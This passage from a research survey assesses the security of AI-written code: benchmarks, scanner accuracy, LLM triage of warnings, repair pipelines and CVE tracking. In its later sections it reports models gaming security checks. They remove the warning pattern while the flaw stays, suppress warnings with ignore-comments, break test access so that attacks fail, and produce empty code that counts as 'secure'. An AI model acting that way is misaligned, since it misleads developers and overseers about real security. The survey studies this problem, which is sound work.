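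*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides tests of this kind for short functions. The model receives a file with a function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the body. The benchmark has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 weaknesses. Each task comes with an insecure sample solution that works and a secure one, which show that the security test distinguishes between them.

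*BaxBench* (2025) asks for the whole server side of a web application. It has 28 scenarios, which become 392 tasks when combined with different programming frameworks. The benchmark runs each application in an isolated container, tries prepared exploits on it, and then searches its files for unencrypted secrets and traces of a successful attack. The exploits succeed against around half of the applications that pass the functional tests, according to Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

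*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features in existing open-source projects. ("Vibe coding" means building software by instructing an AI agent, with little supervision.) An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, produced working code for 57% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about 79% of the working solutions were insecure. The problem remained when the requests included hints about the likely vulnerability.

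The researchers chose requests for which human programmers had committed vulnerable code, so the original human solutions would all have failed too. The result therefore does not show that agents write less secure code than people do. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that over 80% of the AI-generated code in a benchmark from the security company Endor Labs contained vulnerabilities, but that rate depends on the choice of tasks, as do the rates in the scan-based tests.

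### The latest scores

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models from seven developers, with 100 attempts at each task, or 380,800 programs in all. For each model they calculated

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure.

Among the developers' newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs (28 ÷ 94) failed the security test.

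Each developer's newest flagship model wrote more code that was both working and secure than its oldest flagship in the study. This is better evidence of progress than the mixed scan results, because every model had the same tasks and the tests measured what the code did under attack. But the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure did not always shrink much. OpenAI's gap fell by 17.5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Google's barely changed because both shares rose by about the same amount.

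Some newer models also brought back old flaws or added new ones. In one task, the program must search a text for whatever the user enters. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek tended to treat the user's input as a regular expression, which is more flexible but lets a user stall the program with an extremely slow search.

Other flaws hardly changed. Almost every model wrote outside input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The same weakness produced 60% of the false alarms in the CodeQL study by Sajadi and colleagues. CWEval counts it as a failure every time and gives it the same weight as a flaw that exposes a whole database, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how serious the failures are.

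The programming tools available to a model can affect the security of its code more than the choice of model does. For tasks that check a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The insecure programs accepted signature algorithms they should have rejected. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it will check a signature, so almost every Python program named it.

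A pass in such a benchmark means that a program withstood input aimed at one weakness. It may still have others.

### Scans and attacks on the same programs

The best evidence on whether scan results match attack results comes from Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*. They collected 899 tasks with both functional and security tests, most of them from a Python benchmark called SecCodePLT, and had a range of models write several solutions to each task. Of the programs, 38,774 worked, and 14,495 of those (37.4%) failed a security test.

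The researchers also ran four scanners: Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. They counted a warning only if it concerned the kind of weakness that the task was about. If the reported rates of 15% and 12% apply to all the working programs, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| | Failed the security test | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,200 | 2,900 | 5,100 |
| Not flagged | 12,300 | 21,400 | 33,700 |
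| Total | 14,500 | 24,300 | 38,800 |

The scanners flagged 15% of the insecure programs (recall), and about 43% of the programs they flagged were insecure (precision). That precision is only 1.14 times the base rate of 37.4%. Among the programs that passed, 36.6% were insecure, so accepting only those programs would have left almost the same proportion of insecure ones as not scanning at all.

The scanners did little better when all the programs were answers to the same task. This comparison matters because some tasks could attract many warnings and few failures, which could hide a real difference when tasks are mixed. The researchers took sets of up to six solutions that included both secure and insecure ones, and picked the one with the fewest warnings from each set. It was secure 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random pick.

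Knowing what the program was for turned out to be more informative than scanning it. One way to score a predictor is the chance that it ranks a random insecure program above a random secure one, where 50% is guesswork. Going only by the type of weakness that the task involved, that chance was 77%. For a scanner that either flags a program or doesn't, with ties split evenly, it is

(recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2 = (0.15 + 0.88) ÷ 2 ≈ 52%.

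Asking the same model again rarely helped either. For 86% of the insecure working programs, all of the model's other working solutions to the same task were insecure too.

The security tests are an imperfect standard because some check for a requirement that the task never mentioned. For one type of weakness, a failure to limit how much memory or time a request can use, 98% of the tasks had such an unstated limit. It is hardly fair to count a missing limit as a failure when nobody specified it, and a scanner can't check code against an unstated limit. The tests can also miss vulnerabilities, so some of the warnings about "secure" programs may have been right.

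There is less evidence on the best models. Rahman, Akil and colleagues tested two on 80 tasks and found that 6% of the working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure. The 13-point gap reported by Santos de Moura and colleagues implies a higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, with at least 13% of its working programs insecure. The smaller test had no tasks in Go or JavaScript, which may explain part of the difference. If 8% of working programs are insecure, a scanner with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 10%.

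Other comparisons rely on human judgement instead of attacks. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite the original evaluation of SecurityEval, an early benchmark, which checked each program GitHub Copilot wrote for one particular weakness. CodeQL found the weakness in 18.46% of the programs and manual inspection found it in 73.84%, so CodeQL caught at most a quarter of the cases found manually.

The result can also depend on the scanner. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports that one set of generated programs received a security score of 99% from CodeQL, 75% from Bandit and 65% from Bearer. Each scanner missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of the 44 programs that the researchers examined more closely.

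### Flaws that consist of a missing check

Rahman, Akil and colleagues attribute the scanners' low recall to models leaving out code that security requires. In their example, a function that stores a user's password as a hash should first add a salt, a random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. If a model omits the salt, the function still returns a valid hash and passes its functional test, and a scanner may find no suspicious line to report. The web shop that shows an invoice to anyone who asks has the same problem.

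This explanation is plausible, but the low recall does not prove it. Scanners also missed most known vulnerabilities in human-written programs. In the Java tests by Li and colleagues, the scanners usually had a relevant rule for the vulnerabilities they missed, but the rule failed to match.

SPLASH is the researchers' attempt to detect such omissions. It uses a second language model as an auditor, in four steps:

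1. It removes the comments from the finished program, so that a reassuring comment can't influence the auditor.
2. It asks the auditor to review the program for security and output a corrected version, and measures how likely the auditor would be to copy each token (a word or part of a word) unchanged.
3. It repeats the measurement with a request to review the program for readability and style.
4. It compares the two probabilities for each token and adds up the positive differences for each statement.

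The difference for a token, which the researchers call audit pressure, is

*d* = ln(*p*_style) − ln(*p*_security).

In one program, a model had used a Python function that runs whatever text it receives as code. At the token after the function's name, the style reviewer had a 51% chance of copying the original and the security reviewer less than 1%, so *d* was at least ln(0.51 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 3.9. The method can also react to a missing check, because the security reviewer would start writing the check where it belongs instead of copying the next line, which would raise *d* there.

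When choosing between secure and insecure solutions to the same task, SPLASH picked a secure one 74.3% of the time, far more often than the scanners. But asking the same auditor for a yes-or-no answer on whether a program contained a vulnerability worked equally well (74.2%). SPLASH is useful mainly because it also points to a likely vulnerable line. The statement with the highest pressure was the vulnerable one in 58% of the insecure programs tested.

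However, that 58% is weak evidence about missing checks. A statement counted as vulnerable only if it had a scanner warning and there was also a failed security test, so the test mostly left out flaws that scanners cannot see. A second test, which did not depend on scanners, compared insecure sample solutions with secure ones. SPLASH's top choice was a line that differed between them in 77% of cases, compared with 27% for a random choice.

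### Attacking code that scanners had passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three security benchmarks and kept the 654 that produced no warnings. A small OpenAI model then flagged 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 of those files. The same model tried to exploit each one in a sandbox and reported success in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed the scan.

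The 12.7% figure mostly reflects deliberately risky programs rather than ordinary AI-generated code. Of the 120 confirmed vulnerabilities, 106 came from a benchmark of such programs. Only 12 came from the collection that the researchers describe as LLM-generated, and its programs were meant to be vulnerable.

Some of the confirmed "exploits" are also weak evidence of danger. The model confirmed all 29 suspected cases of poor randomness, but Pourleyli and colleagues note that the confirmation often showed only that a random number generator was not designed for security, which the model had already identified when it flagged the case. Such agreement is likely when the same model both flags flaws and confirms them.

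The number of exploitable files could also be higher than 83, since the model never attacked the 419 clean files in which it suspected nothing. Nobody attacked the flagged files either, so the study can't show whether files that passed the scan were safer than those that didn't. It does show that a file can pass two scanners without a warning and still be exploitable.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the sharpest disagreement. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes a competing analysis tool, and ran that tool on 250 programs from five models. For 90 of the programs, it proved mathematically that some input would trigger a flaw. Six established scanners together flagged two of those 90, both for a risky function unrelated to the proven flaw.

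Many of the proofs concern the amount of memory that a C program reserves. If a program needs space for *n* numbers of four bytes each, it computes 4*n*. A 32-bit result cannot exceed 2³² − 1 and starts again from zero, so for *n* = 2³⁰ + 1 the program would reserve

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) − 2³² = 4 bytes

for over a billion numbers. The proof establishes that such an *n* exists. It does not establish that an attacker can supply it, because the tool treats *n* as free to take any value, whereas the rest of a real program might never allow more than 100. On the 64-bit computers that most servers use, memory sizes normally have 64 bits, and this multiplication would not overflow at all.

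Blain and Noiseux triggered six of seven selected flaws in test programs, so some of the findings are real. But the comparison counts only flaws that their own tool had proved, which guarantees that tool a perfect score. The comparison is better evidence that scanners rarely report this kind of arithmetic than that they miss 98% of exploitable flaws.

### Five agents, fifteen applications

In a widely reported test from December 2025, the security start-up Tenzai had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three complete web applications. All five received the same instructions, which described the features but did not ask for security. Reports usually give a total of 69 vulnerabilities, a figure the blog xhack-net traces to a post that Tenzai's researcher Ori David published in January 2026. The team's own summary of a talk at AppSec Day Israel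 (2026) gives 70.

Each agent's code had between 13 and 16 vulnerabilities. "Our conclusion was that we don't really have a winner," David told Holmes and McLaughlin in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*.

The team found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in any of the 15 applications. The agents avoided SQL injection by consistently sending visitors' input to the database separately from the command. Their code often failed to sanitise input against cross-site scripting, but the frameworks it used to display pages made the input harmless. A scanner could therefore have correctly reported missing sanitisation where there was no exploitable vulnerability.

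This may help explain why models passed only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks in Veracode's scan-based test. The tasks were short pieces of code, and a framework elsewhere in a real application might have prevented the attack.

The agents did badly at authorisation (deciding who may do what). They managed simple rules but struggled with more complex ones, even though the instructions spelled them out. They also made mistakes in business logic when the instructions left something unsaid, and they almost never added protections that nobody had requested, such as a limit on login attempts. Most of these flaws leave no pattern in the code for a scanner to detect.

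Tenzai used three scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk) and two AI agents to look for vulnerabilities, and people verified every finding. The talk summary gives only a combined total, so it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the scanners would have found alone. Tenzai also sells an AI hacking agent, and three applications are a small sample for generalizing about what agents do well.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined applications that people had put online. They searched GitHub for projects in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service for building applications by chat, had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and code. They randomly selected 200 of the 984 such web applications that had a public address.

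Two AI coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities. Another agent checked whether outside input could reach each one and tried to confirm it with a harmless request to the live application. This left 1,287, and two of the researchers reviewed these and kept 1,186. The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high severity.

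The applications averaged about six vulnerabilities each, compared with fewer than five in Tenzai's test. Broken access control was again among the most common problems. Injection was also common, which suggests that Tenzai's clean result on injection does not hold everywhere. The study did not compare these applications with human-made ones, and small websites that amateurs build by hand might be no more secure.

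### CVEs traced to AI-written commits

Since May 2025, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology has looked for published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the laboratory counted six such CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

The tracker's description of its method, Vibe Security Radar, sets out how it links a vulnerability to an AI tool:

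1. It collects security advisories from public databases, including the US National Vulnerability Database, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses a version of the SZZ method to find the commits that may have introduced the flaw.
3. It checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or the email address of a bot.
4. A language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was, and then judges whether the AI-signed commit introduced it.

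The last step matters because SZZ often identifies the wrong commit as the source of a flaw. However, a language model then determines which cases are counted, and the laboratory warns that it may misclassify borderline ones.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard lists 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026. The tracker had gone through 46,831 advisories but could trace a fix for only about 11,200 of them (24%).

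The tracker can't detect tools that don't sign their commits, so its list is bound to be dominated by tools that do, as Claude Code normally does with a co-author line. Of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard, eight involve Claude Code and two Devin. This could reflect how many people use these tools and how reliably they sign, and it isn't evidence that their code is worse. Signatures can also suggest that a tool was used when it wasn't. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that authors declare this information themselves and that a tool's name can coincide with a person's.

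The tracker can miss many vulnerabilities in AI-written code. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that OpenClaw, an AI assistant, has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. Most of the signatures of AI authorship are gone, so the tracker could confirm only around 20 cases. Those cases still made up over a quarter of the tracker's total of 74 at the time, so its monthly figures depend heavily on how closely people were examining one program.

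Zhao described the total as a lower bound, not a ratio. The tracker could not determine who or what wrote the code in most of the other cases, so 78 out of 46,831 (0.17%) is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused.

The counts also don't measure how risky AI-written code is, because they don't account for the number of AI-written commits that could have introduced a vulnerability. Suppose AI tools signed one million commits in the months that led to January's figure and six million in the months that led to March's. The count would have risen almost sixfold, but the rate would have stayed at about six CVEs per million commits.

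Growth on that scale is conceivable. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted about 2.2 million commits from three agents (GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Claude Code and Google's Jules) in one snapshot of public repositories, and none in an earlier snapshot. Even a correct rate would need to be compared with the same rate for human commits and adjusted for the surge in CVE reporting during 2026.

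For bugs in general, that census did compare AI commits with a baseline. The AI commits preceded bug fixes by people less often than chance would predict. The researchers think this is mainly because developers give agents a lot of maintenance and bug-fixing work, so it doesn't show that the agents' code is better either. Still, the result gives a very different impression from a rising count of CVEs.

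### Did warnings come before these CVEs?

No published study seems to have tested whether scanner warnings in AI-written commits predicted later CVEs. The Georgia Tech tracker records which commit introduced a flaw, but it does not use scanner warnings. A test would require scanning those commits and a comparison set of AI-written commits that have not led to a CVE.

With 78 cases, such a study could detect only a strong link between warnings and vulnerabilities. If scanners flagged 15% of the vulnerable commits and 12% of the others, as they did with the programs in the SPLASH study, they would flag about 12 of the 78. They would flag about 9 if warnings were unrelated to vulnerability, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

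The recent cases on the dashboard suggest that a clean scan might be much better evidence of security for some types of flaw than for others. One case is a cross-site scripting vulnerability, a type of flaw that scanners have rules for. In another, an OpenClaw setting that was supposed to admit only listed users let everyone in when the list was empty.

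## What happens when AI systems review the warnings and fix the code?

Language models can remove most of a scanner's false alarms, but some also discard real vulnerabilities. They can also rewrite code to remove most of its warnings, but this is weaker evidence of security than it seems. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but an independent check confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

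### Sorting real warnings from false alarms

The flagged line alone is often not enough to tell whether a warning is correct, so the published filters collect the surrounding code before a language model assesses the warning.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI model to filter CodeQL's warnings. It takes the route that CodeQL reports for a suspicious value, retrieves the code between the steps, and notes which functions the value passes through. The model receives this information along with 10 to 20 rules about the type of weakness, including rules about operations that people often mistake for sanitisers. Its answer must follow a fixed format and include a confidence level.

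The researchers tried ten models on 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects. They compared the warnings with the projects' security fixes and labelled 23 as true and 35 as false alarms. GPT-5 removed 32 of the false alarms and kept all 23 true warnings. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b removed 33 false alarms, but its reported precision implies that it discarded five true warnings. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept every true warning but removed only eight false alarms, although it had been among the best models on the synthetic OWASP Benchmark. All three are now well behind the best models.

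The extra context made a large difference. When GPT-5 saw only the warning and a few lines of code around each step, its F1 was 0.62 instead of 0.96. (F1 here measures how well the model identifies false alarms.)

Keeping all 23 true warnings is encouraging, but a filter that loses up to 15% of true warnings (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval) could still get that result. Two projects also supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms and no true warnings, and another supplied 11 of the 23 true ones, so the test contained fewer independent problems than warnings.

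In *QASecClaw*, Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026) had the model Qwen 3.5 Plus check Semgrep's warnings on all 2,740 programs in the OWASP Benchmark. False alarms fell from 560 to 64, while true warnings fell from 1,273 to 1,233. Of the 40 true warnings lost, 33 concerned trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes outside data with data it treats as trustworthy. The paper's text gives 48, but that includes 15 flaws that Semgrep had already missed. Ameen and colleagues suggest that these cases depend on the application's design and security policy, which a model may not be able to work out from the code.

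The filter keeps every warning in a batch if the model returns no usable answer. This happened in about 10 to 15 of roughly 122 batches, so the model may never have evaluated some of the 64 remaining false alarms.

Ameen and colleagues did not test QASecClaw on real projects, where its precision would probably be much lower. About 70% of Semgrep's warnings on the benchmark were true, but *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 4% of CodeQL's 865 warnings on 120 real Java projects were true. If a filter removed the same shares of true and false warnings from CodeQL's results as QASecClaw did on the benchmark, about 36 true warnings and 94 false alarms would remain. Precision would be about 28%, which is much better than 4% but far below the 95% on the benchmark.

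Guan and colleagues' own filter, Memoir, learns from past false alarms. A model writes down why each one was false, for example because a web framework made the input harmless before displaying it. The system groups similar reasons into general patterns. For each new warning, it retrieves up to five patterns and checks whether they apply before deciding if the warning is a false alarm.

Using GPT-4o, Memoir removed every false alarm in its test set, about 125 of them. It also discarded three of the six true warnings. The paper's headline F1 of 98.8% largely hides this, because deleting every warning without reading any would have scored almost as well:

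precision = 125 ÷ 131 ≈ 95.4%, recall = 100%, F1 ≈ 97.7%.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that preserving true warnings is still difficult. They also ran ZeroFalse with GPT-4o on their test set and report that it kept about 42% of the true warnings. Neither figure is precise, because the test set had so few true warnings.

| Filter and model | Test | False alarms removed | True warnings discarded |
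|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFalse, GPT-5 | Seven real projects | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| ZeroFalse, gpt-oss-20b | Seven real projects | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 |
| QASecClaw, Qwen 3.5 Plus | OWASP Benchmark | 496 of 560 | 40 of 1,273 |
| Memoir, GPT-4o | Real projects | All of about 125 | 3 of 6 |

Memoir also had a trial on production software at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. It cut false alarms from 30 to 6 for CodeQL and from 149 to 8 for another scanner, XCheck. The paper does not report how many true warnings it discarded, but the published precision figures allow an estimate:

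true warnings = false alarms × precision ÷ (1 − precision).

Filtering raised XCheck's precision from 65% to 85%, but combined with the warning counts, those rates imply that the number of true warnings fell from about 277 to 45. For CodeQL, the number fell from about 22 to 13 by the same calculation. Either the filter discarded most of XCheck's real findings or the published figures are inconsistent. Either way, the trial is poor evidence that the filter is safe to use.

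### Scanners as gates on AI-generated code

A gate checks code before a project accepts or publishes it, and can block it. Surikov's pipeline checks code at about the same point but tries to repair it instead. After a Claude model writes a program, CodeQL and Bandit scan it while a second copy of the model reviews it. The pipeline adds background material, such as known attack techniques and examples of past vulnerabilities, to the reviewer's comments. The first model then revises the program, and the scanners check it again.

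Surikov gave the model making the repairs only the reviewer's comments and the background material in one version, and added the scanners' findings in another. The table shows the average number of scanner findings per program.

| Model | First draft | After repair, without scanner findings | After repair, with scanner findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
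| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |

Overall, findings fell by 42% in the first version and 57% in the second. The larger drop in the second is unsurprising, since the model had seen the findings that would determine its score. The first version is a fairer test of the reviewer, though its result was also measured by scanners. Surikov did not attack the programs or test whether they still worked, so a repair that removed a feature along with its warning would have counted as a success.

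Even by the scanners' standard, between 15% and 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and version, introduced a type of finding that the first draft did not have. Between a quarter and a third of the programs still had at least one finding after the second version's repairs.

*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a gate that can block a software package from being published. The gate is a response to an accident in March 2026, when Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a debugging file containing about 512,000 lines of the tool's source code. The cause was a packaging mistake, so a scanner looking for flaws such as SQL injection would not have caught it.

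VibeGuard looks for debugging files that reveal source code, faulty packaging settings, passwords and keys, risky dependencies, and private files that do not belong in a release. By default, it blocks a release that has any critical or high-severity finding, or more than five medium-severity ones.

The gate made the right decision on all eight projects in Xie's test, blocking seven and passing one. But Xie had built all eight for the test, including a replica of the Claude Code accident. Only one project was sound, which is far too few to show how often the gate would block a good release. The test also had no borderline cases, since the strictest and most permissive policies led to the same eight decisions.

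A gate that checks the code itself for vulnerabilities can stop only those its scanner detects. On one of the three benchmarks that Lunghi and colleagues used, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

### Teaching a model to avoid insecure code

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, May 2026) compared four ways to improve a model's code. The study used ten partly written programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, each designed to invite a particular weakness. Five models, now well behind the best, completed each program ten times in each language.

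Three of the methods changed the prompt. The researchers showed the model its insecure code and asked it to avoid the same mistakes, gave it a security checklist, or had it write its own instructions for secure programming. The fourth was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Averaging the results in the paper across models gives these reductions:

| Method | Reduction in total severity | Reduction in programs with a weakness |
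|---|---|---|
| Insecure example | 20% | 12% |
| Security checklist | 44% | 36% |
| Model's own instructions | 60% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning (four models) | 80% | 65% |

The fine-tuning result is less impressive than it looks, and it does not show how much fine-tuning would help with an unfamiliar task. The training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs used in the test, so the models had effectively seen the answers. The researchers also selected those examples with CodeQL, the main tool they used to judge the results.

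All four methods sometimes introduced new types of weakness. On average, fine-tuning did so in about 11% of the combinations of program and language, and the prompts did so in 20% to 23%. One cause was code that the models added for security. For example, a model might validate a visitor's input with a regular expression so inefficient that an attacker could use it to stall the program.

Some of the original weaknesses may have mattered little, because the models often filled in placeholders such as "your_username", which the study counted as hard-coded credentials. The study also missed at least one weakness. One task tested whether a model would check the type of an uploaded file, and the study did not record that weakness in any of the programs the models wrote before the researchers applied the four methods. But one of those programs, a Go program printed in the paper, saves any file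 a visitor uploads without checking its type. The researchers recorded only a different weakness, in how the program handles the file's name.

### Does a repair remove the flaw or only the warning?

A second scan can't always distinguish a real repair from a change that hides the flaw from the scanner. In the web shop example, the simple text rule would stop matching if someone built the same dangerous query one line earlier, but the program would be just as vulnerable.

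Rescanning the code is an established way to check repairs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, lists several systems that do this, including one that reruns the detector that found the original problem. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a stronger check, which repeats an attack on the repaired program to see whether the attack still works.

A repair that stops one attack may leave another open. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives the example of PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files. The fix for one vulnerability, CVE-2020-1747, was incomplete, and attackers could still make the library run their code. The remaining flaw received a separate entry, CVE-2020-14343.

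Older repair tools rarely produced a working fix. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites research in which automated tools produced a testable patch for only about 20% of real vulnerabilities. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking the program, so the tools repaired roughly 9% of the vulnerabilities overall. Today's models can probably do better, but a count of patches is a poor measure of repair because a patch can leave the flaw in place or break the program.

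Sometimes an AI system removes a warning on purpose without changing the program's behaviour. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is correct. If so, it repairs the code. If not, it usually adds a comment telling the scanner SonarQube to ignore the line. This is a sensible way to handle a false alarm, but the comment also hides any true warnings on the same line. The warning count falls by the same amount whether the agent repaired a flaw, dismissed a false alarm or wrongly dismissed a real vulnerability.

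### When warnings become the target

A warning count is most informative when the code was not written to satisfy the scanner. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are insecure, and a scanner flags 60 of them along with 70 secure ones. A flagged program is then about 1.5 times as likely as average to be insecure.

Now suppose an AI agent rewrites every flagged program until it has no warnings. In half of the 60 insecure ones it removes the flaw, and in the other half it removes only the pattern that the scanner detects. All the warnings are gone, but the number of insecure programs has fallen by only 10%, from 300 to 270. The scanner no longer helps find those 270, because none of the 1,000 programs has a warning. Even if the agent had removed the flaw from all 60, 240 insecure programs would remain, with no warnings to tell them apart from the rest.

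Lunghi and colleagues tested something close to this situation. They ran Semgrep each time a model finished a line. If Semgrep gave a warning, their system deleted the flagged code and told the model about the problem, in a comment or in the prompt, before the model continued. They also tested existing methods that repair a program after the model has finished it.

The 12 comparisons used RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners flag typical solutions to them. An independent language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, decided whether each program was secure. Its verdicts confirmed a significant gain in two comparisons. The feedback may also have helped in the other ten, because a small improvement can easily go undetected with 73 tasks. Warning counts alone would have made the feedback look far more effective, since they improved significantly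 in all 12 comparisons.

Feedback helped in some cases. Putting the warning in the prompt raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. This worked best where a local change was enough, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser.

Having models fix the warnings could also break the application. The benchmark BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from any network address so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep warns about this setting, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. The tests could then no longer reach the application, so attacks on it failed. Counting only warnings or successful attacks would have made the application look safer.

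Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result for scanners in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They let GPT-5.4 mini revise its answers to the 119 CWEval tasks over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. The model never saw the benchmark's tests, which determined whether each program worked and was secure. The table compares the improvement measured by the feedback method itself with the improvement on those hidden tests, in percentage points.

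| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own measure | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, which attacks the program and examines what happens | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A language model reading the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Security tests written by a language model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL's feedback led to a small improvement, equal to eight of the 119 tasks, and CodeQL's own measure did not exaggerate it. A language model's verdict on the code was the most clearly wrong of the measures. Replacing a scanner with an AI reviewer therefore doesn't prevent such errors, and in this experiment it made them worse.

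Training a model to satisfy an analyser can weaken the analyser as a measure of security more than a few rounds of revision can, because training changes the model itself. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-generated code, reports that models rewarded only for satisfying an analyser drift towards writing short or empty programs. One project it covers found that models learn that "generating no code is always 'secure'".

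Also rewarding programs for passing functional tests discourages that shortcut, but it does not make the security measure independent of the training reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a model trained to pass tests with as few Bandit findings as possible, then measures the security of its code with Bandit too. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models with several different security rewards and scoring them all on separate tests. Every model improved on the measure it was trained on, but those trained with FALCON did better on the separate tests than those trained with a static analyser. Combining the two rewards worked better than either alone.

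There is good evidence that a falling warning count can overstate an improvement in security. It is still conjecture that the remaining warnings predict vulnerabilities less well than before. None of these experiments compared the lift of warnings before and after the code was optimised, or followed real projects to see whether a gate made later CVEs harder to predict.

### AI reviewers that work without a scanner

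AI reviewers can find flaws without a scanner, but they seem to judge a program much more accurately from a record of what it did than from its source code. In a test by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right about 61% of the time when it read source code and 88% of the time when it read a record of what happened during an attack. Reading the code means thinking through many possible runs of the program, whereas the record covers only one.

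FALCON makes use of this difference:

1. One model writes scripts that attack the program, without stating what the correct result would be.
2. The system rejects scripts that fake a success, for example by opening a secret file themselves and then reporting a leak. It rejected about 11% of scripts in tests with coding agents.
3. It runs the remaining scripts in an isolated environment and records what the program does.
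4. Fixed rules look for crashes and signs of a successful attack, and a language model judges only the cases that the rules can't settle.

If an attack succeeds, the coding model receives the script and the record as evidence of what to fix. A failed attack shows only that this attempt did not work. The same limit applies to LetterBomb, an Android exploit generator.

The benefit was smaller on larger pieces of software. In SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed the security tests from 20% to 25%. By comparison, roughly 70% passed the functional tests.

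These studies do not show whether AI reviewers judge AI-written code as strictly as human code. In Surikov's pipeline, the same model wrote and reviewed each program, and there was no human-written code for comparison. A model may well overlook its own mistakes. Rahman, Akil and colleagues found that when a model wrote an insecure solution, its other working solutions to the same task were usually insecure too. That suggests the model consistently misses certain security problems when writing code, but they did not test whether it also misses them when reviewing code. A direct test would give the same reviewer human-written and AI-written programs with equivalent flaws, without revealing who wrote them.

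### More findings than fixes

Finding flaws faster does little for security if nobody has time to check and fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI systems have found in other people's software. In a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix.

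The low share does not mean the other reports were wrong. Many may have been recent, and for each one a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing and release a new version. If each report took four hours, the 4,866 open reports would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Some of the software probably depends on a few volunteers.

Checking may be a bottleneck even before maintainers receive a report. Anthropic's programme had about 23,000 findings by late July. If the ledger is complete, most of them had not been reported to maintainers by November.
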